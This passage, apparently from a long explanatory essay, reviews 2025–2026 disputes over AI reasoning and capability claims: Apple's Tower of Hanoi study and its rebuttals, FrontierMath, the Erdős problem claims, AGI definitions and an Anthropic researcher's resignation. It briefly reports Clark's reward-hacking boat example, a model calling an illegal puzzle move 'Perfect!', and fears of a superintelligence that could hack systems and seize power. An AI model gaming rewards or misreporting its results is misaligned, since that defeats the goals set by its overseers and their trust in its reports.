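| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Dropped from the revised paper |

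The list of moves fits within the length limit only up to twelve disks. The prompt also asked for the full list in both the working and the answer, and two copies of the twelve-disk list take 81,900 tokens, which is over the limit. The objection about length is therefore sound for towers of twelve disks or more, and Apple's team later removed everything above twelve. But the models failed at eight disks, where a list takes up 4% of Claude's limit. Marcus conceded in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that Apple's team should have dealt with the length limit, but he also made this point about eight disks.

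The position of the mistakes also counts against the objection. A model that only ran out of room would make correct moves until it stopped, but in the eight-disk puzzle the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

The most widely shared reply made the objection look much stronger than it was. Alex Lawsen, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) with Claude Opus, which the first version named as lead author. He later said he had meant the paper as a joke. The first version assumed that a model writes out the entire list of moves again after every move. For M moves that takes about 10 × M(M + 1)/2 tokens, which is 20,160 for six disks and 81,280 for seven. By this estimate, the models would have run out of tokens almost exactly where they began to fail.

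But they do not write out their solutions that way, as several readers pointed out. The arithmetic also contradicted Apple's data, in which reasoning models solved more than half of the puzzles that needed about a hundred moves, the length of a seven-disk solution. Lawsen corrected the formula in a second version, which puts the limit at twelve or thirteen disks and acknowledges that the models failed well before it. He kept his conclusion but changed the reason for it, arguing that the models had chosen to stop early. As evidence he cited a model that broke off a Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long". Models do sometimes abbreviate, but that does not by itself explain the wrong moves that Apple's program found.

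Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) at the Spanish National Research Council tested the objection in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, and ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. Although each answer was short, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. The copies made mostly legal moves but kept looping.

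### River crossings that nobody could solve

Lawsen's other main objection was correct. With a boat for three, River Crossing has no solution for more than five pairs. Apple's researchers had tested six or more pairs with that boat and marked every attempt as a failure, so correctly answering that the puzzle was impossible would also have scored zero. In the revised paper they dropped these cases, explaining that larger groups need a boat for four, which changes the nature of the puzzle. They did not say outright that the original versions had no solution, but they replied that the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable.

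Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with only solvable puzzles, and Gemini did far better. It reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat, using up to 200 crossings. It also had little trouble with a two-person boat, which Apple had used for its three-pair puzzle. Its worst results came with four and five pairs and a three-person boat.

With four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so every actor stays with their own agent. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings that repeat the same step. With three seats and five pairs, very few sequences work, and the solver has to find one. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had also argued. Apple's result at three pairs holds for the models it tested, but not for reasoning models in general.

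Shojaee and colleagues also printed a failure that neither the length limit nor the impossible puzzles can explain. Claude was working on two actor-agent pairs, and its instructions included a correct solution for two pairs as an example of the format. Claude rejected several legal positions as illegal, then accepted a crossing that left an actor with the wrong agent and called the result "Perfect!"

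### What failing at eight disks shows

Lawsen also asked several models for a short Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude, o3 and Gemini nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate. Listing every move would have taken about 330,000 tokens.

Lawrence Chan of METR gave this point the most weight in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. According to The Decoder's summary, he argued that it makes little sense to judge the language model without a tool for running code, since chatbots such as ChatGPT come with one. He thought the models' shorter reasoning on large puzzles showed good judgement, since a sensible person would also look for an alternative to writing out thousands of moves.

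Apple's team and Marcus both answered with the example of a mathematics exam, where software could do the integral but the teacher wants to know whether the student can. The Hanoi program is also in many textbooks, so a model may produce it from memory. Marcus added that if models need code to solve the puzzle, this supports the hybrid systems he had long argued for. Apple's experiment tested what the network can do unaided, but Chan is right about what people can do with an AI product, and predictions of what AI will achieve need to take that into account.

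Even for the network alone, a sudden collapse in accuracy does not prove that it lacks the method. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, a number that roughly doubles with each extra disk. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it solves the puzzle in that many moves with probability p^(2ⁿ − 1). A person or model that knew the method but got one move in a hundred wrong would therefore solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and nine disks 0.6%.

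Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) give this formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, but they also propose that a model that really followed an algorithm would get worse gradually, a test that their own formula undermines.

A constant error rate does not quite explain Claude's results on the Tower of Hanoi. Solving eight disks means solving seven, moving the largest disk, and solving seven again, so the success rate for eight disks would then be roughly the square of the rate for seven. If Claude solved seven disks between 50% and 80% of the time, it should have solved eight between 25% and 64% of the time, but it almost never did. Its errors must therefore have become more frequent as the puzzle grew.

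*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) presents a better version of the idea. In its experiment, models had to give the first c moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The disks carried random labels so that the models could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed for large c, as in Apple's test, and the curve matched a formula for small random errors that accumulate. The researchers concluded that the models had not failed to reason. Apple's team had tried to rule out chance by running R1 at temperature zero. R1 then failed at eight disks, which it had solved 18% of the time at the normal setting. This rules out unlucky word choices as the cause, but small inaccuracies inside the network would remain. Lawsen had also mentioned accumulating errors but dismissed them on the grounds that models can recognise their own limits, though that explanation has held up better than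 the one he preferred.

Later models still collapse on long tasks without tools. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and found that accuracy was high at small sizes and then dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on an artificial task that requires long chains of exact steps. At a depth of 127, each model got 3 of 100 problems right, and at 255 Sol got one and Opus none. When the models could run code, accuracy in one comparison rose from 1% to 88%. Stronger models have since overtaken Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8.

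Marcus was therefore right that language models cannot be trusted to carry out long procedures by themselves, and that success on a small case is little evidence of success on a larger one. The forecast he based on this weakness was much less accurate. In mid-June 2025 he quoted with approval a software engineer's description of language models as "decent solvers of already solved problems". AI agents contradicted that description in 2026 by settling open mathematical questions. Marcus can fairly call an agent working with proof-checking software a hybrid, but the ideas in the agents' proofs were not already on the web.

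### The joke and the press

News sites took Lawsen's paper at face value. On 13 June, 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple's LLM 'reasoning collapse' study* (2025) called it a "detailed rebuttal", and VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* stressed that an AI had co-written it. The paper's first version listed "C. Opus" of Anthropic as lead author. Lawsen later removed the name because the preprint server does not accept an AI as an author.

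Many readers blamed the mistakes on Claude. Lawsen says the assumption behind the faulty arithmetic came from a person who had read a draft, and that Claude's original section used the simpler formula, which turned out to be correct. He says he ran the experiments and spotted the impossible river crossings himself.

Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes a blog post in which Lawsen explained that he had expected people to see that his paper was satire. He wrote that he realised he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly receive serious submissions of about the same quality.

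In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus wrote that the most popular rebuttal was an "error-ridden joke" and that Apple's findings still looked basically correct. He was right about the output limit, an objection he had answered before the joke came out. But he did not mention the impossible river crossings in that post or in his seven replies, and they were a real error in Apple's paper whatever Lawsen's intentions. The programmer Simon Willison thought the Apple paper had received far more attention than it deserved. He credited Marcus with collecting the best objections in one place, and was not surprised that Marcus found none of them convincing.

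On 20 November 2025, after the joke had been explained, Shin (2025) published notes from a machine-learning journal club in Austin that cited Lawsen's paper as the work of Anthropic researchers. A colleague at Anthropic told him it was satire, and six days later he added a correction at the top, apologising for not having checked the source.

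## 2025 and early 2026: arguments over product launches, mathematics claims and the word AGI

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, which it kept unpublished. Like Apple's puzzles, the benchmark was meant to test models on questions they had not seen in training. Earlier models such as GPT-4 scored under 2%, according to Meyer (2025) in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated its reasoning model o3, which scored a little over 25%.

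### Who had seen the questions

On the day of the demonstration, Epoch AI updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support. In January a contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. While OpenAI was paying for the problems and had most of the answers, the mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to email the problems or put them in online editors, in case they leaked.

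Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in the replies. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch AI from naming its funder until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had the solutions to all but 50. The contract had never barred Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI had told only a few of them. Besiroglu had mentioned the 50 problems as a safeguard, but Epoch AI was still preparing them. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote on Reddit that nobody at Epoch AI had yet verified the 25% score, though he believed it was genuine.

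Marcus told *Fortune* that the presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful" and designed to make OpenAI look closer to AGI than it was. He wanted the company to say whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly.

A lab that has a benchmark's questions can gain from them without training on them, by using the benchmark to choose between versions of a model. Suppose twenty versions would each solve 25% of such problems in the long run. On a test of 300 problems, chance would give their scores a standard deviation of about 2.5 points (√(0.25 × 0.75 / 300)), and the best of the twenty would score nearly 30% on average. Choosing that version could raise the reported score by a few points, but not from 2% to 25%. Training on the answers could produce an increase that large, and nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI did so.

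After OpenAI released o3 in April, Epoch AI ran the test itself and got about 10%. The released model was a different version that used less computing power for each answer, so both scores may be accurate, but customers could not buy the version that had scored 25%.

### Bender and Bubeck on whether chatbots understand

On 25 March 2025 Bender publicly debated Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, at the Computer History Museum in California. At Microsoft, Bubeck had led the 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which found early signs of general intelligence in GPT-4. The moderator asked whether language models understand or only mimic their training data.

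Bender repeated the argument from "Stochastic Parrots" that readers supply the meaning of a model's text. She added that people understand one another through context and cues from the speaker as well as words. She called the claim that such a system understands extraordinary, and said nobody could verify it while the training data stayed hidden. In her view, judging a system's responses to typed text tests only how closely it models that data.

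Bubeck answered that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder". He thought people could judge a system's understanding only by questioning it to see how deep it could go, and suggested they ask whether the chatbot had helped them understand something.

In the Computer History Museum's account, the debaters agreed on more than the format would suggest. Neither thought that benchmarks show understanding, and both disliked describing chatbots as if they were people. Bubeck also dislikes the term "AI", because he thinks language models are intelligent in a different way from humans.

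Bubeck's test is too easy to pass, since Bender expects people who chat with a fluent program to supply the missing meaning themselves. Bender's position is too hard to disprove, because if every good answer counts as a reflection of the training data, no answer could count against it. A correct answer to a question that nobody had answered before could change both their minds. Bubeck said on stage that models were starting to grapple with such problems in mathematics. That October, he and his colleagues seemed to announce ten such answers.

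### Altman, Marcus and GPT-5

In June 2025, a few days after the Apple paper, Altman published "The Gentle Singularity", an essay claiming that humanity was close to building superintelligence. Marcus replied on X with a picture of Altman's face on a portrait of Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos had deceived its investors. He asked whether she too had made bigger and bigger promises that were harder to keep.

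Altman wrote that he could not tell whether Marcus was "a troll or just extremely intellectually dishonest", and pointed to hundreds of millions of happy users. Marcus replied that he would praise OpenAI if Altman had not "massively overstated what the technology can do". Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic*, sides with Marcus. Altman's figures were a good reply to the suggestion that OpenAI was another Theranos, whose product did not work, but not to the charge that he exaggerated what was coming, because people can like a product whose maker exaggerates.

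OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, after Altman had spent years building up expectations for it. He called it a significant step towards AGI, then told CNBC a few days later that AGI was "not a super useful term". Some customers asked for the older models back, and Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the release.

Coverage of GPT-5 swung towards Marcus within two weeks. In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, Marcus lists friendly pieces from CNN, *The New Yorker* and *The Wall Street Journal*, and says that his verdict on GPT-5 drew over 163,000 views. In *The New Yorker*, Cal Newport compared the training that follows pretraining to souping up a family car, and wrote that "no amount of tweaking will turn it into a Ferrari". Marcus also complained that Musk, LeCun and Altman had mocked him for years and never agreed to debate him. LeCun had debated him in 2017, though that was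 before these models existed.

Journalists also linked the launch to a fall in the stock market. *'It's almost tragic'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes a sell-off that took $1 trillion off the value of America's 500 largest listed companies. Marcus blamed it mainly on GPT-5, but investors had also just read a survey in which 95% of companies' trials of generative AI had failed, and had heard Altman talk of a bubble. Shares rose again that Friday after the head of the US central bank hinted at lower interest rates. Because the fall had so many possible causes, it is weak evidence of how good the model was.

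Marcus's judgement was milder than the headlines. He told *Fortune* that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model" but not the leap people had been led to expect. That assessment has held up, and OpenAI's later figures confirm that its pretraining work had stalled.

The larger conclusion, that language models had run their course, proved wrong within a year. Newport's comparison failed because the tweaking he had in mind, mostly reinforcement learning, kept producing large gains while pretraining stood still. Marcus's claim that language models would not lead the way to AGI remains unresolved. He had also suggested that GPT-5 was starting to look like Altman's Waterloo, but nine months later an OpenAI model solved one of the best-known problems in geometry.

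### Ten problems that were already solved

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved questions, some with cash prizes. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that lists them and marks each as solved or open.

In mid-October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted on X that GPT-5 had "found" solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Other OpenAI researchers, including Bubeck, posted similar claims. Most readers took the posts to mean that GPT-5 had worked out ten new proofs.

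Bloom replied that the claim was "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he does not know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found such papers for ten of the problems. Hassabis of Google DeepMind commented, "This is embarrassing." LeCun, then still at Meta, joked that OpenAI had been "hoisted by their own GPTards". Weil deleted his post. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that staff who had spread the claim apologised.

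The word "found" was literally true, so it is hard to tell whether the wording was careless or spin. The Decoder notes that Bubeck knew what GPT-5 had contributed and used the ambiguous phrase anyway. Weil's description of the problems as "previously unsolved" was false.

Some critics then understated what GPT-5 had done. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote in Bloomberg that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. Finding the papers was harder than that suggests, because mathematicians in different fields describe the same problem in different words. Bloom, who knows these problems as well as anyone, had missed all ten. Bloom called GPT-5's ability to search the literature "useful and impressive enough" without exaggeration. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, thought AI could help mathematicians most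 at the time with this kind of tedious work.

The correction took days, while FrontierMath's funding took months to become public. Bloom's list and the papers GPT-5 had found were public, so anyone could check Weil's claim against them. Rivals also had a motive to look for the mistake. Hassabis competes with OpenAI in mathematics, but his criticism was correct.

### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

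Erdős found a way to get more from the grid. Take points with whole-number coordinates and count the pairs that are 5 units apart instead of 1. Because 3² + 4² = 5², a point has neighbours at that distance diagonally as well as straight along the grid lines, twelve in all. Each pair involves two points, so a large grid has about 6n such pairs, and shrinking the whole picture to a fifth of its size turns every 5 into a 1. Longer distances that are sums of two squares in more ways do better still. With the best choice, the number of pairs grows like

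n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed with him.

OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton has since shown that δ can be 0.014. The gain is small until n is very large, since n^0.014 does not reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10²¹, but a fixed exponent eventually beats one that keeps shrinking. The model replaced the grid with points from more complicated number systems, in which far more numbers lie at distance exactly 1 from zero, and it used ever larger systems as the number of points grew. Number theorists had long known the tools that show such systems exist, but hardly anyone had expected them to matter for points in a plane.

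This time people checked the claim before OpenAI announced it. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, also of OpenAI, verified the proof. OpenAI then showed the proof to nine outside mathematicians, including Bloom, who had corrected Weil seven months before. They rewrote it in a shorter form that people could follow and published it with their own comments on the day of the announcement, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

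Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* points out that OpenAI had asked for the companion paper, so the company chose its own examiners. That would be a serious objection to a benchmark score, but any mathematician can check a published proof line by line, and an error would damage the reputations of the nine examiners as well as OpenAI's.

Timothy Gowers, who holds the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, first heard the news from Bubeck on a video call. He mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture, and spent the evening adjusting his view of the world. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. He thought a proof would have needed a major new idea, while a program might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

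Gowers then tried to gauge the result's difficulty by asking how many hints an expert would have needed. The most useful hint would have been to look for a counterexample, since he had never thought of doing so. Another would have been to replace the grid with a similar number system. He guesses that the full list is fairly short, and shorter than the one for a famous 2010s proof about distances between points. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's leading journal, "without any hesitation". He also bets that progress will not level off soon.

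Bloom is less enthusiastic about what mathematicians learned. He thinks the result shows that number theory has much more to offer geometry than they suspected, but that it doesn't provide new geometric tools, which a proof might have done. Someone who holds that language models only recombine their training data could point out that each ingredient had already been published. The combination was new, however, and the answer contradicted what most of the literature assumed. If Bender's view is compatible with that, it is hard to see what result would contradict it.

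### How often the models fail

OpenAI had tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems but did not say in its announcement how many the model failed to solve. Tao raised this in a lecture that summer, complaining that labs announce their successes but not their failures.

Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI answered the complaint in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). They fixed a list of 68 open conjectures in advance and gave five models one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and up to 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs or disproofs in Lean, without human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable settled none.

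In further attempts, often with larger budgets, Astra settled three more, including a question Erdős had asked in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection adds up to a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős believed that the largest number in a set of n must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra showed that no fixed fraction works. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, and 63 of the conjectures are still open.

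Bloom picked these problems because they were hard and interesting, so solving two of the 68 is a better result than it sounds. He had long objected to people using his full list to measure AI, since many of the problems that models had solved were obscure ones that standard techniques could solve. He makes an exception for the unit distance conjecture and two others, which many people had worked on and written about. The test also understates the models' mathematical ability, because a model can have a correct argument and use up its budget while translating it into Lean. Still, the test gives a failure rate, which no company announcement had included.

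### Two essays in February 2026

Between the withdrawn claim and the confirmed one, two essays told very different audiences that AI had already crossed a threshold.

Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, wrote *Something Big Is Happening* for friends and relatives outside the industry, and it drew tens of millions of views on X. He compared the moment to February 2020, when few people had noticed the coming pandemic. He wrote that AI now did the technical part of his job, and that he could describe the software he wanted, go away and come back to find it finished. He expected other office workers to have the same experience soon.

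Marcus dismissed the essay as hype and objected that Shumer gave no data to show that the finished software was free of errors. Shumer had also cited METR's estimates of how long a task AI can handle without mentioning that they refer to software tasks a model completes only half the time. A model with that success rate would complete three such tasks in a row, on average, once in eight attempts.

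Marcus made the stronger argument about METR's numbers, and one programmer's experience is weak evidence about lawyers or accountants. But Shumer was describing something real about programming. Redwood Research's forecast for the end of 2026 partly supports both of them. Redwood expects that the programming jobs AI can finish half the time will be far longer than the ones it can finish reliably.

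The other essay had appeared in *Nature* about a week earlier. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued that today's language models already have general intelligence. Their starting definition, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

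Chen and his co-authors argue that the definition does not require a machine to know everything or master every skill, since no person does. It also does not require a machine to work like a brain or outdo the best humans. They sort the evidence into three levels, as Johnson explains in a summary for their university. The lowest is ordinary conversation, and in a 2025 experiment judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next is expert work, such as gold-medal results in student olympiads. The highest is revolutionary science, which hardly any person achieves. They think current models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit other people with intelligence on much less evidence.

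In their reply, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus objected that this lowers the standard for AGI. They take AGI to mean reliable, flexible competence in a wide range of situations, including new ones. They argue that a good score on the Turing test proves little, because Eugene Goostman, a much simpler chatbot, was once reported to have passed it. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and ask how a general intelligence could have so small an effect.

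The argument from productivity is weak. Companies take years to reorganise around a new tool, as Narayanan and Kapoor stress, so small gains are compatible with very capable models. The complaint about reliability is stronger, and the two definitions differ mainly over this point. Chen and his co-authors compare the machine with an individual human, who also misremembers and makes things up, while Quattrociocchi and his co-authors compare it with what people can normally count on from one another.

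Quattrociocchi and colleagues appeal to a definition from 2007 by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which exists as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the reward the agent can expect to earn there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The formula suits their emphasis on breadth but fits the rest of their case less well, because it measures only what an agent achieves, not how, while they insist that behaviour alone cannot show intelligence. It also sets no threshold score for AGI, so it cannot show whether AGI has arrived.

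The definition used by Chen's side has problems too. In the comments at Daily Nous, a philosophy blog, Daniel Story pointed out that the essay defines AGI by human abilities but calls requiring a body "an anthropocentric bias", although controlling a body is a human ability. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, raised an old objection to judging intelligence by behaviour. In principle, a table that listed a good reply to every possible message would hold a perfect conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. The example shows that good answers alone do not guarantee intelligence. But somebody would have to write the replies in the table, and in May a model gave an answer that nobody had supplied.

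Executives use the term AGI more loosely than either group of academics. In 2026 R&D World collected some of their definitions. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived, by which he meant an AI agent that could make a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like his at zero. Brockman of OpenAI considered himself "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years, though with odd gaps in its abilities.

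Marcus suggested in a lecture at the Royal Society in London that AGI might not be the right goal for now. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of proteins.

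## September 2026: a researcher's resignation and the argument over motives

People who doubt the labs' claims about AGI usually suspect salesmanship. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the Trump White House's adviser on AI, also suspected it in the labs' warnings. On the podcast *All-In* in May 2025, he granted that mass unemployment and a superintelligence beyond human control were "legitimate things to worry about". But he thought Anthropic had an agenda and was hyping these risks far beyond the evidence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article, presents his remarks as foresight.

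### Sacks against Clark

In October 2025 Sacks said what he thought the agenda was, just after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. Clark said that people who look closely at today's AI instead find "a real and mysterious creature".

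Clark's main example came from 2016, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI. They trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat never finished the race. It kept circling back to hit a barrel that gave a high score, bouncing off walls and catching fire, for as long as the game ran. Clark thinks a language model trained to satisfy a vague goal such as "be helpful" has the same problem. He also said that AI was already writing parts of the software that labs use to build its successors.

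On 14 October Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Clark's talk could be read as hinting at a lobbying plan. He said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" and that the labs should tell many more people what worries them. But he asked the public to demand information from the labs, such as economic data, figures on users' mental health and details of misaligned systems, and Anthropic would have been among the first companies to bear the burden of providing it.

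Sacks's accusation depends on fixed costs. A hypothetical safety audit costing $5 million a year would take half the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million, but only 0.07% of the $7 billion a year that Anthropic was then earning. A rule that applies equally to every company can therefore shut out small rivals.

Amodei (2025) replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. The imaginary audit would cost a company at that threshold 1% of its revenue. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

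His reply is convincing about SB 53, which mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures, but it would be less convincing about a licence. In August 2026 Sacks attacked a plan for a body that would test models before release, which he said Amodei and Hassabis both backed. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. A wait for testing can protect established companies even if the tests are free, because they can keep selling their existing models while a newcomer has nothing to sell. Fortune (2026) responded that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

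Neither argument shows that the fear is fake. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged from years of reporting on companies that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Liron Shapira, a commentator who wants AI development to stop, agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincere but thought this made the company worse. He argued that if the people most worried about AI are building it, everyone else has permission to build it too. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, replied in the same debate that Anthropic was well placed to work on the problem, though he would prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

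Both sides also had a stake in the argument. Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said in the same post that his investment firm had put money into it (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks was defending a federal policy of light regulation that he had helped write.

### Coxon's thread

The argument reached the general public on Tuesday 8 September 2026. At 8:04 that evening, Eastern time, Jacob Coxon announced on X, from an account with almost no history, that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.

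Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade ends, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He wrote of his two employers, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He expected superhuman systems to arrive soon and to be able to hack anything and acquire real power. He also asked other lab researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind.

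His complaint was narrower than many headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that the researcher called the labs' safety work inadequate under competition, not fake. Researchers see the danger and carry on because they think a rival will move faster if they stop, and he did not think private companies should decide alone whether to continue.

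At 9:27 p.m. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he added, and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and he did not think the company was clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who runs another Anthropic safety team, also backed Coxon.

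Hubinger's admission about the plan is better evidence than his 10% estimate. He is in a position to know whether Anthropic has a plan, and the admission embarrassed the company weeks before it was due to sell shares. The estimate is a personal judgement about an event that has never happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, people who had spent weeks on a similar question still gave final estimates that differed by more than a hundredfold.

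The thread's view count rose quickly. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported 115 million views on 9 September, and Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) reported over 150 million the next afternoon. The count had reached 173 million by 25 September. The Associated Press wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several.

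Coxon had given outsiders little to check. Forlini complained that he offered no emails, no screenshots and no proposal for a law. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon was not really blowing the whistle, because he had revealed nothing private about either company. The journalist Taylor Lorenz thought such vagueness would spread fear and produce terrible policy. When *Wired* asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, Coxon said, "No, not yet."

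These critics are right that the thread consists of testimony about what colleagues believe, plus a forecast. It contains no evidence of wrongdoing. But the marketing charge had put such testimony in doubt, and a departing employee and two current employees are relevant witnesses to what their colleagues believe. Forlini also saw an advantage in the lack of detail, since other researchers might speak up more readily if they did not need proof. Contracts and whistleblower law also limit what an employee can safely publish.

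### What his doubters found

Coxon had been at Anthropic for about four months, though the commentator Jordan Schachtel argued from a conference photograph that it was under two. Either way, Coxon had observed the company from the inside only briefly, but he had spent most of his career at its main rival, which he accused of the same thing.

He told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. He also owned OpenAI shares, which is hard to reconcile with the marketing theory. He had accused OpenAI too of gambling with people's lives, and the shares would probably lose value if the thread led to strict rules or a pause.

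The doubts about how the thread spread are better supported. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive story about the resignation 18 minutes before Coxon posted, so he had already briefed the paper. According to Infobae, he told CNN that he had written the thread in a shared document with a friend and had asked others to repost it and help it go a bit viral. He told *The Washington Post* that about ten people in a group chat had helped.

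On 9 September, Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out". Coxon answered, "Not at all." Two weeks later, the news site Pirate Wires published a report about DEY. Ideas + Influence, a communications firm that represents Yudkowsky. The report cited an email from the day of the Fox interview in which the firm tried to book Coxon for another interview. Two people with knowledge of the arrangement also told Pirate Wires that the firm was working with him. Neither Coxon nor the firm answered the site's questions.

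Coxon told the *Post* that he had worked with no organisation before posting, and an email from the day after does not contradict that. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) objects that Baier had asked about the whole process of coming forward. That objection is fair, and "not at all" was at best a misleading answer, because Coxon's friends had helped with the launch. But as Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes, the report does not show that he made up his warnings. It also lists Timnit Gebru among the firm's past clients. Gebru has spent years attacking the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, so using the same publicist is poor evidence that people are promoting the same message.

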